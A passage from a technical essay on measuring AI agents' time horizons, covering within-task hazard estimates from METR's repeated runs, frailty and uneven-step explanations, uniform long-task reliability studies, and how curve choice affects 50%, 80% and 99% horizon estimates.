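Zhao applied the estimator to both releases of METR's data, using tasks with at least two runs and models with at least 60 such tasks. The first release had 33 such models, with 66 to 169 tasks each, and the second had 20, with 193 to 228 tasks each. Tasks in the same family resemble one another, so Zhao calculated the margins of error by resampling whole families 1,000 times. The releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

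No model's 95% interval for k lies entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. Zhao produced more than 600 such intervals by varying the tasks and weights, and none was entirely in that range. Many of the intervals include values on both sides of 1, so the results don't show a falling hazard, but they aren't evidence against one either.

The results are more definite for the strongest agents. Zhao defined frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, and there were five in the first release and ten in the second. Runs launched together might share a technical fault, so the most careful analysis uses only pairs of runs from different batches, which started more than an hour apart. Only five of the ten frontier models in the second release had enough such pairs. The table converts Zhao's estimates of 1/k to k.

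| Agent | k in the first release (95% interval) | k in the second release (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.7 (1.3 to 5.1) | – |
| o3 | 2.6 (1.3 to 5.8) | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.7) |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 (1.9 to 8.1) | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 (1.3 to 6.2) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 (1.6 to 33) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.9 (1.04 to 3.7) |
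| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.8 (0.95 to 3.6) |

All five intervals in the first release are above 1, as are three of the five in the second. Taken at face value, a k of 2.6 means the hazard triples each time the agent's progress doubles. About a sixth of the cumulative hazard of a one-hour task would come in the first half hour.

These intervals slightly overstate the certainty. In Zhao's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 95% of the time, and Zhao did not correct for the large number of intervals. The results also depend on the log-logistic formula. When Zhao replaced it with a flexible declining curve, every interval included 1 and was too wide to be informative.

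The result also depends on the source of the human times. When the analysis includes all pairs of runs, nine of the ten frontier models in the second release have intervals above 1. When it includes only tasks that people completed under timed conditions, none of the ten do. In the first release, the same restriction leaves three of five with intervals above 1.

Part of the reason is a loss of precision, since few of the longest tasks have measured times. But the estimates also change with the set of tasks used. Across all eligible models in the second release, the median estimate corresponds to a k of 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with only human-timed tasks and 1.0 with only tasks whose times were estimated.

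Each group of tasks alone gives a lower k than the two combined, so combining them may create part of the apparent rise. This would happen if tasks with estimated times are harder than their recorded lengths suggest, because such tasks are most common at long lengths. However, only 13 of the 20 models had enough tasks with estimated times, so the medians are not strictly comparable. Zhao mentions changing task composition and timing errors as possible explanations but doesn't settle on either.

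### Correlated runs and selective reruns

Runs of the same task can agree for reasons other than its difficulty. Tran-Truong and Le cite a shared prompt template and the state of a cache. Such agreement brings the two-run curve closer to the single-run curve and makes the hazard seem to rise. In one of Zhao's examples, the true k is 2, but a correlation of 0.1 between runs raises the estimate to 2.7.

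Zhao looked for this problem by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Across all models, the extra correlation within batches was −0.04 in the second release and 0.01 in the first, neither distinguishable from zero. Explaining away any frontier model's estimate in the second release would require a correlation of at least 0.26, and the data rule out an extra correlation within batches that large.

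In the first release, the required correlation is at least 0.57, but the interval for the frontier models extends to 0.82. The cross-batch results are therefore essential for that release. They remove the effect of faults confined to one batch, but not the effect of problems that carry over between batches.

A permanently broken task is equivalent to a task with infinite frailty, so the identity still holds if broken tasks are equally common at every length.

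Reruns can also distort the estimate, because tasks with only one run cannot contribute. METR says it often has to restart runs when its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. If those tasks differ in difficulty from the rest, and the difference changes with length, the identity can fail.

Zhao constructed two cases where the hazard is constant but the analysis includes tasks selectively. The estimated k is 0.87 if each task's chance of inclusion equals the agent's failure rate on it, and 0.58 if it equals the agent's success rate. Either kind of selection would hide a rising hazard, but other kinds might exaggerate one, and we can't tell from the results alone which kind occurred.

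Analysts can introduce the same bias by removing tasks that seem uninformative. In another of Zhao's examples with a constant hazard, dropping the tasks that every model passed or every model failed lowered the estimate to 0.59.

### Tasks that change with length

The two-run method, like the single-run curve, can mislead if longer tasks are harder per minute. In the earlier example, each task's hazard is constant but is 23% higher with each doubling of task length. The method gives a k of 1.3 in that case because it can't distinguish a risk that rises during a task from one that is higher throughout longer tasks.

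A fairly small trend of this kind could overturn some of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5 in the first release, an increase of 21% per doubling would lower the bottom of the interval to 1. For the three second-release models with intervals above 1, increases of 2% to 17% would do the same. If longer tasks are instead easier per minute, the true k is higher than the estimate.

If the mix of task types changes with task length, the estimate of k can be too low or too high. Zhao gives examples in which the true k is 2, but mixing two kinds of task produces an estimate of 1.4 or 3.1.

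Random errors in recorded human times, as when one person happens to work slowly, are unlikely to explain a high k because they make the estimated k too low. In Zhao's calculations, errors the size of those in a single human timing raise the estimate of 1/k by about 6%, and errors the size of those in researchers' estimates raise it by about 11%.

If instead the true times scatter around the recorded times, the errors behave like extra frailty and leave k unchanged. Zhao also used METR's method of adding noise and extrapolating back to zero noise. This raised the frontier models' median k from 2.6 to 2.9 in the first release and from 1.9 to 2.3 in the second.

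Systematic errors in measured task length can make the estimate of k too high. This would happen if leaving out failed human attempts understates the lengths of long tasks the most, because those tasks would then seem harder per minute than they are.

### How uneven steps imitate a rising hazard

The method can also show a rising hazard when every step is drawn in the same way. In the earlier chain, each step independently has a 10% chance of being a coin flip and otherwise always succeeds. The task fixes which steps are coin flips, so they occur at the same points in a second run.

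One run passes the average step with a chance of 0.95, as before. The average chance that two runs both pass it is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925. Over n steps, the two success rates are 0.95ⁿ and 0.925ⁿ. To find the length at which a single run does as badly as the pair, divide the logarithms:

ln(0.925) / ln(0.95) ≈ 1.52

Two-run success after n steps therefore equals single-run success after about 1.52n steps. Setting 2^(1/k) equal to 1.52 gives a k of about 1.66, which looks like a clearly rising hazard even though later steps are no riskier than earlier ones. Averaged over tasks, a run that has survived so far always has a 5% chance of failing at the next step.

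The calculation goes wrong because the spread of difficulty changes with length. About 59% of five-step tasks contain no coin flips, compared with 0.5% of fifty-step tasks. Easy and hard stretches average out over a long task, so difficulty per step varies less among long tasks than among short ones. Dropping the Weibull form doesn't help, because the weaker result also requires the same spread of frailty at every length.

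The size of the effect depends on how often the agent gets past a hard step. Suppose rare hard steps occur at a constant average rate and the agent passes each one with probability q. One run fails at a hard step with probability 1 − q. At least one of two runs fails there with probability 1 − q², which equals (1 + q)(1 − q). This is 1 + q times the risk for a single run, so the chance that both runs succeed at length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at length (1 + q)t.

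This factor is always between 1 and 2, so hard steps scattered at a constant rate give a k of at least 1 and never make the hazard seem to fall.

The pooled curve in this example is exponential, unlike METR's. But if hard steps are consistently more frequent in some tasks than in others, and this variation is the same at every task length, the pooled curve can be log-logistic with any slope up to 1. The factor is still 1 + q. So a constant average risk within every task can produce both a flat success curve and a high estimate of k.

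To match the cross-batch estimates for the five frontier models in the first release, agents would have to pass between 18% and 35% of their hard steps. To match the five estimates from the second release, they would have to pass between 36% and 59%. The explanation doesn't quite fit o3 and GPT-5 in the first release because their fitted slopes are slightly above 1, though those slopes are uncertain.

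A third run could help detect uneven steps. In the Weibull frailty model, two-run and three-run success rates give the same k. But with hard steps that the agent passes 30% of the time, two runs give a k of 2.6 and three runs give 3.3.

Zhao compared the two estimates and found a significant difference for only one of the ten frontier models in the second release and none of the five in the first. But the gap in this example is 0.08 on the 1/k scale, and the cross-batch intervals are at least 0.4 wide, so the comparison may not be sensitive enough to detect a gap this small.

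### Rising risk or fixed blockers?

In the extreme case, q is zero and the agent never gets past a hard step, perhaps because it lacks a skill or consistently misreads one instruction. All runs of a task then have the same outcome, and the estimated k is infinite. But the agent doesn't become less reliable as it works, since any run would have failed at the same step.

Nguyen and Fithian found an 83% rate of unanimous results, which fits this explanation. But GPT-5 had mixed results on some tasks near its horizon, so not every obstacle is the same from run to run.

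The hazard could also rise within tasks, perhaps because errors build up. Zhao thinks the data fit either compounding errors or task difficulty that grows faster than the time humans need. If difficulty is the explanation, the prefix assumption fails, and a high k is not evidence about what happens during a run.

The remedy depends on why the agent fails. If errors accumulate, restarting from a clean state or checking more often late in the task could help. If the agent hits a fixed blocker, another attempt will fail at the same place, so someone has to help with that step or assign a different agent.

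Whatever the cause, strong agreement between runs makes retries less useful. In the rough GPT-5 calculation, one run succeeds 50% of the time and two runs both succeed 42% of the time, so a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 58%. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each run, a second attempt would raise it to 75%.

### Four successes in a row

Agreement between runs makes long streaks of success more common. In *The reliability gap*, Merlet Echavarría (2026) measured the task length, in human time, at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. According to Zhao, this four-run horizon was on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's first release and 2.39 times shorter in the second.

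An agent with a two-hour horizon on single runs would thus have a four-run horizon of about 51 minutes. In the frailty model, the ratio of the single-run horizon to the four-run horizon is 4^(1/k), so with a constant hazard (k = 1) the four-run horizon would be a quarter as long, or 30 minutes. If the agent always passed or always failed each task, the two horizons would be equal.

The measured ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6, lower than most of the frontier estimates above. However, Merlet Echavarría averaged over a different set of models and fitted the curves differently. The preprint treats the ratio as a gap in reliability and doesn't use it to study the hazard within tasks.

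Steps of uneven difficulty can also explain these ratios. If hard steps are scattered through a task and an agent passes each with probability q, the four-run horizon is shorter by a factor of 1 + q + q² + q³. This factor matches both measurements if q is about 65%. More runs at the same length can measure more precisely how often runs agree, but only experiments that vary the length of the same kind of task can show whether later steps are riskier.

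## What happens when one kind of task is run at several lengths?

METR's data contain each task at only one length. Researchers can instead use a task made of many similar steps, such as adding up a long list of numbers one at a time. They can make the task as long as they like, keep the steps about equally hard, and mark each step right or wrong. They can then measure the within-task hazard directly, without the prefix assumption.

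These tasks also differ little from one another, since a program generates them all by the same rule. Any differences can only make the hazard seem to fall, so if the measured hazard rises, the risk really does rise within runs.

### Running sums and the effect of earlier errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and the plan, so the model only has to carry out the steps. The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

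All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate of 5% per turn would also put that chance below 50%, so the researchers measured accuracy turn by turn as well. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. By this measure, accuracy fell as the turns went on.

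Accuracy measured this way isn't quite the hazard, because it includes turns that come after an error. A second experiment comes closer to measuring it. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The hazard describes the case where that history is entirely correct. In that case, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard rises. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect over the 100 turns, which suggests an almost flat hazard.

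Putting errors into the history lowered accuracy further, even for the largest of these models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Hard tasks could explain why Rahman and colleagues found that agents' wrong steps cluster, but they can't explain self-conditioning here, because Sinha and colleagues chose how many earlier answers were wrong. Self-conditioning can't affect the risk of a first error, since the history contains no errors yet. It matters when a run can continue after a mistake and still succeed, as in most software work.

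By contrast, Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when they were correct. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have the same effect. The experiment shows that earlier errors don't raise the risk for the Qwen3 reasoning models, but it doesn't show that their hazard is flat.

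The researchers also measured how many additions frontier models could do in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Each figure is only one point on a model's success curve, so it doesn't show whether the hazard rises.

### A ledger of 400 records

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard directly. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, received a ledger of 400 records one at a time, each with a short code and two numbers. It had to number the record, copy the code and add the two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Serval scored these components separately, using 20 different ledgers on each of two machines.

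On the first machine, the hazard for recognising duplicates rose about sixfold, from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data are also consistent with a modest rise. In 8,000 steps, the model made no errors in numbering the records.

The error rate for duplicates rose because later steps were harder, with more to remember. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model did no worse in the second half, missing 4 of 100 duplicates compared with 7 of 120 in the first. The additional errors came from duplicates of much older records, which can occur only late in the ledger, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. Later steps may also be harder in long software projects, since a late change has to fit with everything the agent has already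 written.

Earlier errors don't seem to explain the rise either. When Serval counted only steps before the first error of any kind, the hazard for duplicates still rose from about 0.1% to 1.3%, though this result is based on eight errors.

When irrelevant text preceded every record, the model lost count in all 20 ledgers. In another test, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. Without feedback, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message stated the correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

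Frailty may matter even here, judging by the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study. Counting errors of any kind, it failed within 25 steps on 5 of 20 ledgers and got through all 400 steps on 6. Across the 20 ledgers, the hazard was about 1.2% per step in the first 25 steps and 0.24% afterwards. It may have fallen because some ledgers are harder for this model than others, or because the first few steps are the riskiest. Repeating the runs wouldn't show which, because under Serval's settings a model gives almost the same answers every time. With only 20 ledgers, the pattern could also be due to chance.

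### Whole answers of increasing length

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, but scored only whole answers. The models had no tools for the three tasks, which were replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table).

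A constant error rate per letter or digit did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task, because success stayed high on short problems and then fell faster than an exponential. A Weibull curve fitted best in 14 of them. At the length where half the answers are correct, the fitted curves correspond to a Weibull shape parameter between about 1.2 and 3.2. Hamilton found 0.6 to 0.9 for state-of-the-art agents on METR's tasks.

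On the letter task with a 13-letter alphabet, success fell to 50% at about 167 letters for GPT-5, 55 for Grok 4 and 16 for Claude Sonnet 4. Although GPT-5 and Grok 4 are reasoning models, their curves were also steeper than an exponential. This doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning, because errors can become more frequent in long answers for other reasons.

Hou and colleagues did not analyse errors by position, so the risk of an error might rise as the model works through a string, or it might be higher from the first letter when the string is long. The second could happen because the model sees the whole string before it starts, and because each prompt contained ten problems, so longer strings also meant much longer prompts. Comparing accuracy on the first ten letters of short and long strings would help to separate the two explanations.

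The study tested whether splitting a problem into shorter pieces helps, which it would not if the hazard were constant. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied Pauli strings in two halves and then joined the results, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136. With three pieces, it rose to 155. Splitting helped Gemini 2.5 Flash less reliably because it often made mistakes when joining the pieces.

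### Do uniform tasks tell us about software work?

The three studies show that a model's error rate can rise with length even when every task is of the same kind. They are less suited to showing that it can fall, because they leave out most of the reasons the hazard might fall. A model adding numbers has no codebase to become familiar with and no tests to write.

They also leave out tools. A coding agent could shift every letter in a string with a one-line program, so the string's length would hardly matter. Sinha and colleagues note that their measure of task success doesn't allow for self-correction, whereas agents on real tasks often recover from errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in agents' work on websites and desktop applications. The agents recovered from 55% of the errors in a set of desktop and browser tasks, but from 33% in another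 set of web tasks.

Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. Zhao and colleagues found that coding agents responded to at least one sign of an error while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Self-conditioning may also occur in real tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled it, though hard tasks could also have caused the agents' repeated mistakes.

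The closest realistic experiment is *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026). An agent writes a program and then extends it through three to eight checkpoints, each with new requirements. It keeps its files but not its earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, but passed all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at only 14.8%. In nearly half of the checkpoints where it passed the new tests, it failed at least one earlier test.

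Across all agents, the share of checkpoints where the program's core features worked fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. A rising hazard could explain this drop, but later checkpoints may also be harder, and a crash counts as a failure at every remaining checkpoint. To separate these explanations, researchers would need runs that start a later checkpoint from correct code. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately left out such runs because they wanted agents to work with their own earlier design decisions.

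### The experiment still needed

Zhao proposes testing nested prefixes of the same task, with several runs at each length and inserted errors. For example, a software project could have four one-hour stages, each with its own hidden tests. Some runs would end after the first stage, some after the second and some after the fourth. If the stages are equally hard and the agent completes the first stage 80% of the time, it would complete all four 41% of the time under a constant hazard. The figure would be 60% under a falling hazard with a within-task shape k of 0.6, and 3% under a rising one with a k of 2.

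Real stages won't be equally hard, so other runs should start at each stage with correct code for the earlier ones. Suppose the agent completes the four stages 80%, 90%, 50% and 90% of the time in these runs. If earlier progress doesn't affect its chances, it should complete the whole project 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 32%, of the time. Comparing each project with its own stages removes the effect of mixing easy and hard projects, and prevents a difficult third stage from looking like a rising hazard.

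*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar comparison. It defines the horizon residual as the natural logarithm of the ratio of predicted to actual success. If the agent completed 16% of runs of the whole project instead of the predicted 32%, the residual would be ln(32/16), or about 0.69. Peng, Lyu and colleagues stress that the residual measures the size of the mismatch but does not identify its cause.

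To find the cause, researchers could vary the history the agent is given. Some runs would start a later stage with no history, and others with a record of correct work on the earlier stages. They could also insert a bug early in some runs and late in others, and measure how often the agent repairs it.

An inserted error can be in the code, in the agent's history of its work, or in both. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues stopped agents after a mistake on a planning task and had other models continue from the same state. When the history was changed to show the correct action but the mistake remained, the models got 44% of the next items right, compared with 50% when the history was unchanged. A truthful note about the mistake raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content. Removing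 an error from the history without fixing the code would therefore not show how an agent performs after correct work.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. Several could be true at once.

| Explanation | Success on the whole project, compared with the prediction from its stages | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Projects differ in difficulty, but progress has no effect | Equal | Some projects have a higher success rate than others at every stage |
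| The agent meets fixed obstacles | Equal | Runs of a project fail at the same stage, even when they start there |
| The agent learns its way around the project | Higher | Later stages go better with a correct history than with none |
| The agent gets better at repairing mistakes | Higher | It repairs the same kind of bug more often late in a run than early |
| Earlier errors cause later ones | Lower | Inserted errors make new errors more likely |
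| A long history causes errors | Lower | Later stages go worse with a correct history than with none |
| Longer projects are harder from the start | Lower | The first stage goes worse when the agent knows that more stages follow |

Researchers would also need to run the tests after every stage, because an agent that fails the first stage might repair its work in the second. Ten runs of one project would measure a 50% success rate only to within about 30 percentage points, so the experiment would need dozens of projects. Researchers would have to make the comparison within each project before combining the results, because pooling the success rates first would reintroduce the frailty effect.

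## What does this mean for fitting and reporting time horizons?

In Nguyen and Fithian's definition, METR's 50% horizon depends only on an agent's average success rate over a given distribution of tasks. That average exists whatever causes the failures, so the definition holds whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a task. You need a theory of failure to use the horizon to predict success at a much higher reliability, or on one particular task.

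A time horizon is defined for a particular distribution of tasks, so an agent has a different horizon for each kind of work. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its software and research tasks. A four-hour horizon measured on METR's mix of tasks may be far too long or too short for another mix.

The choice of curve has little effect on the 50% horizon if the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares an exponential curve with METR's logistic one on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves gave similar horizons and much the same ranking of the language models. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient formula and makes no claim about how a model's reasoning degrades on harder problems.

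### Extrapolating to high reliability

A 50% success rate is of little use for many jobs. METR says some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, so readers may want to convert a 50% horizon into a 99% one. The table does this for an agent whose 50% horizon h is four hours. The second row gives the general formula for a success rate p.

| Success rate | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
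|---|---|---|---|
| p | h · ln(1/p)/ln 2 | h · (ln(1/p)/ln 2)^(1/κ) | h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β) |
| 10% | 13 hours | 30 hours | 62 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 46 seconds |

The Weibull and log-logistic horizons differ by only six minutes at 80% but by a factor of almost four at 99%, where the exponential's horizon is 17 times the Weibull's. On short tasks, the failure rate is roughly proportional to t under the exponential, t^κ under the Weibull and t^β under the log-logistic. Making failures ten times rarer therefore requires tasks about 10 times shorter under the exponential, 46 times shorter under the Weibull and 18 times shorter under the log-logistic.

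Curves fitted to real results can differ even more. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull and logistic horizons are about equal for success rates between 20% and 80%, but the Weibull horizon is 10 to 100 times shorter at the highest success rates. Ord gives a 20-fold difference at 99%. This may be partly because many fitted log-logistic slopes are steeper than the 0.8 in the table. With a β of 1.1, close to GPT-5's slope in the first release, the four-hour agent would have a 99% horizon of 3.7 minutes, 18 times the Weibull horizon.

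Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Frailty weakens the case for the Weibull because the average success curve over a mixed suite may not have the shape expected for a single task. A mixture of constant hazards with gamma frailty of variance 2 gives the four-hour agent an 80% horizon of 45 minutes, close to the log-logistic's 42 minutes, and a 99% horizon of 97 seconds, twice the log-logistic's.

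METR's suite can't show which of these figures is right, because its 12-second tasks are single-step SWAA questions, and an agent's failure rate on those reveals little about its failure rate on very small pieces of software work.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. It estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contains. Basic statistics gives a similar number, because an agent has to pass about 300 tasks in a row before an analyst can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 99%.

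Broken tasks are an even bigger problem at the 99% level. If 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible to pass, no agent can reach 99% at any length, so every agent's 99% horizon is zero. The same flaw would barely change a 50% horizon in the middle of the suite's range.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons. This may be right, but the growth rate doesn't determine how long those horizons are. If an agent's successors have the same success curve shifted towards longer tasks, all their horizons double together, whether the 99% horizon started at 12 seconds or 3.5 minutes.

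Even the 80% horizon depends partly on performance at other lengths. METR warns that its two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. If an agent improves on tasks it passes only 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can fall, because better results on long tasks make the fitted curve shallower.

### A typical task or a random one?

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of passing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a randomly drawn task of that length.

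Suppose that on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, the four-hour agent's success rate follows a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.5. Its 80% horizon on these tasks is then 95 minutes. Suppose also that half of the tasks in the suite are as hard for the agent as typical tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a quarter as long.

At 45 minutes, the agent would pass a typical task 92% of the time. It passes tasks in the hard half 61% of the time and those in the easy half 99%, an average of 80%. The random-task 80% horizon is therefore 45 minutes, less than half the typical-task 80% horizon. Hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it, because the success rate on easy tasks can't go above 100%. At four hours, the agent passes tasks in the hard half 11% of the time and those in the easy half 89%, so both 50% horizons are four hours.

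*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated both kinds of horizon for METR's agents. The item-response model gives each task a random difficulty around the level that its human time predicts. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones, while METR had published 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long, because METR ignored differences between tasks of the same length and so computed something close to the typical horizon.

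Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, replied in the comments that METR's method comes closer to the random-task horizon because the regression includes every run on every task near a given length, hard or easy. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed. A model with no term for differences in difficulty can still account for them with a shallower slope.

The worked example supports Kwa and Barry. A log-logistic curve through the pooled results at 45 minutes and four hours has a slope of 0.82, compared with 1.5 on typical tasks. Fitting that curve would give the random-task horizon without modelling difficulty. Moss accepted that METR's method does not compute the typical horizon, but doubted that a logistic curve could capture the random-task horizon without explicitly averaging over task difficulty.

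The two sides also disagreed about how much tasks differ. Kwa read the results for the last agent in Moss's data, probably Claude Opus 4.5, as showing an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on randomly chosen ones. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry's similar model was also meant to estimate the random-task horizon, but its 80% horizons for recent leading agents were about twice METR's.

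Barry's explanation was that Moss had counted errors in human times as differences in difficulty. Many tasks have only an estimated human time. Barry had heard that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average. Moss's model uses a single spread for all tasks, so bad estimates make the tasks look more unequal in difficulty and lower the random-task horizon. Barry had treated tasks with estimated times separately from those with measured times, and defined the horizon only for the measured ones. Moss agreed that this could explain the difference, but said that with one recorded time per task, the answer would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

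Kwa thought that removing errors in human times would raise METR's 80% horizon to the true horizon for a random task, and that also removing differences in difficulty would raise it further, to the horizon for a typical task. METR wants only the first correction, because someone delegating an unfamiliar task doesn't know whether it is hard. A simple way to check Moss's lowest figures is to average the success rates on tasks of about that length.

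The choice between the two horizons changes forecasts too. If ability grows linearly in Moss's model, agents reach an 80% horizon of one month of work in February 2029 on typical tasks and in October 2030 on random ones. Assuming accelerating growth instead shifts the dates about as much, to February 2028 and January 2029, and Moss found that both kinds of growth fit the data equally well.

### How much depends on the fitted curve?

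In March 2026, Barry wrote a note for METR that compares a dozen or so ways of fitting the same results. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, and the alternatives aim to reduce their influence. One version multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Barry took this idea from research on human reliability, in which people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. Other versions use a curve with thicker tails, minimise squared errors, or average nearby results without assuming any formula.

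For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents, by up to 35%, and raised their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was the agent most sensitive to the choice of method because its horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. There were few results beyond the 50% point to constrain the curve, so even the 50% horizon depended on the curve's formula.

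Barry also combined several of the curves with METR's correction for errors in human times. Before the correction, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 8 hours 20 minutes with a slope shared by all agents, and between 11 and 12 hours with the ordinary logistic, the logistic capped at 99.5%, and the Weibull. Afterward, all four horizons were between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Much of the disagreement between the curves may therefore come from errors in the longest human times. But the agreement after correction could be misleading, since all four figures rely on the same estimate of those errors.

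Some other choices mattered less. Capping every human completion time at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, and removing the penalty on steep slopes lowered them by up to 20%. Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. It often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and METR's published intervals already include this uncertainty.

### Forecasts for one task or one kind of work

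Under the half-life model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. This rule holds for a single task with a constant hazard, but it underestimates success on longer tasks when the pool mixes tasks with different hazards.

Suppose each task has a constant hazard and that eight-hour tasks are as varied as four-hour ones. A four-hour task with success chance p then has an eight-hour counterpart with chance p², and the pooled success rate at eight hours is

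E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

where E is the average over tasks and Var(p) is the variance of their success chances. Squaring the pooled rate leaves out the variance. If the agent always passes a third of the four-hour tasks, always fails a third and has even odds on the rest, as GPT-5 roughly did near its horizon, it passes half of them overall. At eight hours it passes 42%, because its chance is still 100% on the first group and is 25% on the last.

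If a four-hour task is known to have a 50% chance of success, extending the same work to eight hours would lower the chance to 25%. The pooled curve can't provide this forecast because it describes success rates across different tasks, not the effect of extending a particular one.

Someone who has seen the agent attempt a task can predict its next run on that task more accurately than they could from the pooled curve alone. In the same example, the agent has a 50% chance of passing a randomly chosen four-hour task. If it passes once, the task is probably one that it always passes, and its chance of passing again is E[p²]/E[p], or 83%. That chance rises to 90% after two passes and 94% after three. If the first run fails, the chance of passing the same task on the next run is 17%.

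The forecast for similar tasks should rise too, but by less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a second task of the same kind has the same success chance as the first, and that otherwise it is no more like the first than a random task is. After the agent passes the first task once, the forecast for the second is halfway between the first task's 83% and a random task's 50%, or about 67%. Nguyen and Fithian's model allows for this similarity by giving each family of tasks its own difficulty.

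A company that delegates only the kinds of work the agent has handled before may therefore see high success rates on four-hour tasks, even if the agent's published 80% horizon is 42 minutes. The agent may also fail some 42-minute tasks every time. But a short record of successes doesn't establish high reliability. Six passes in six runs rule out only success rates below 61%, with 95% confidence.

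### Better ways to fit and report

METR could fit one slope for all agents, the version that predicted best in Barry's tests. But with a shared slope, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same for every agent. If the slope is 0.8, each agent's 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon, so publishing both tells readers no more about how the agents differ than publishing one.

A flexible curve would let the results at each length influence the 80% horizon more directly. METR recommends a spline that can only decline with task length for large enough benchmarks. It hadn't adopted one itself, partly because the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters, and partly because it wanted a method readers could easily understand. When Barry fitted a separate spline to each agent, the predictions were no better than with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian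 had more success with a single spline for all agents, which needs fewer parameters. No spline can give a 99% horizon without suitable tasks at that length.

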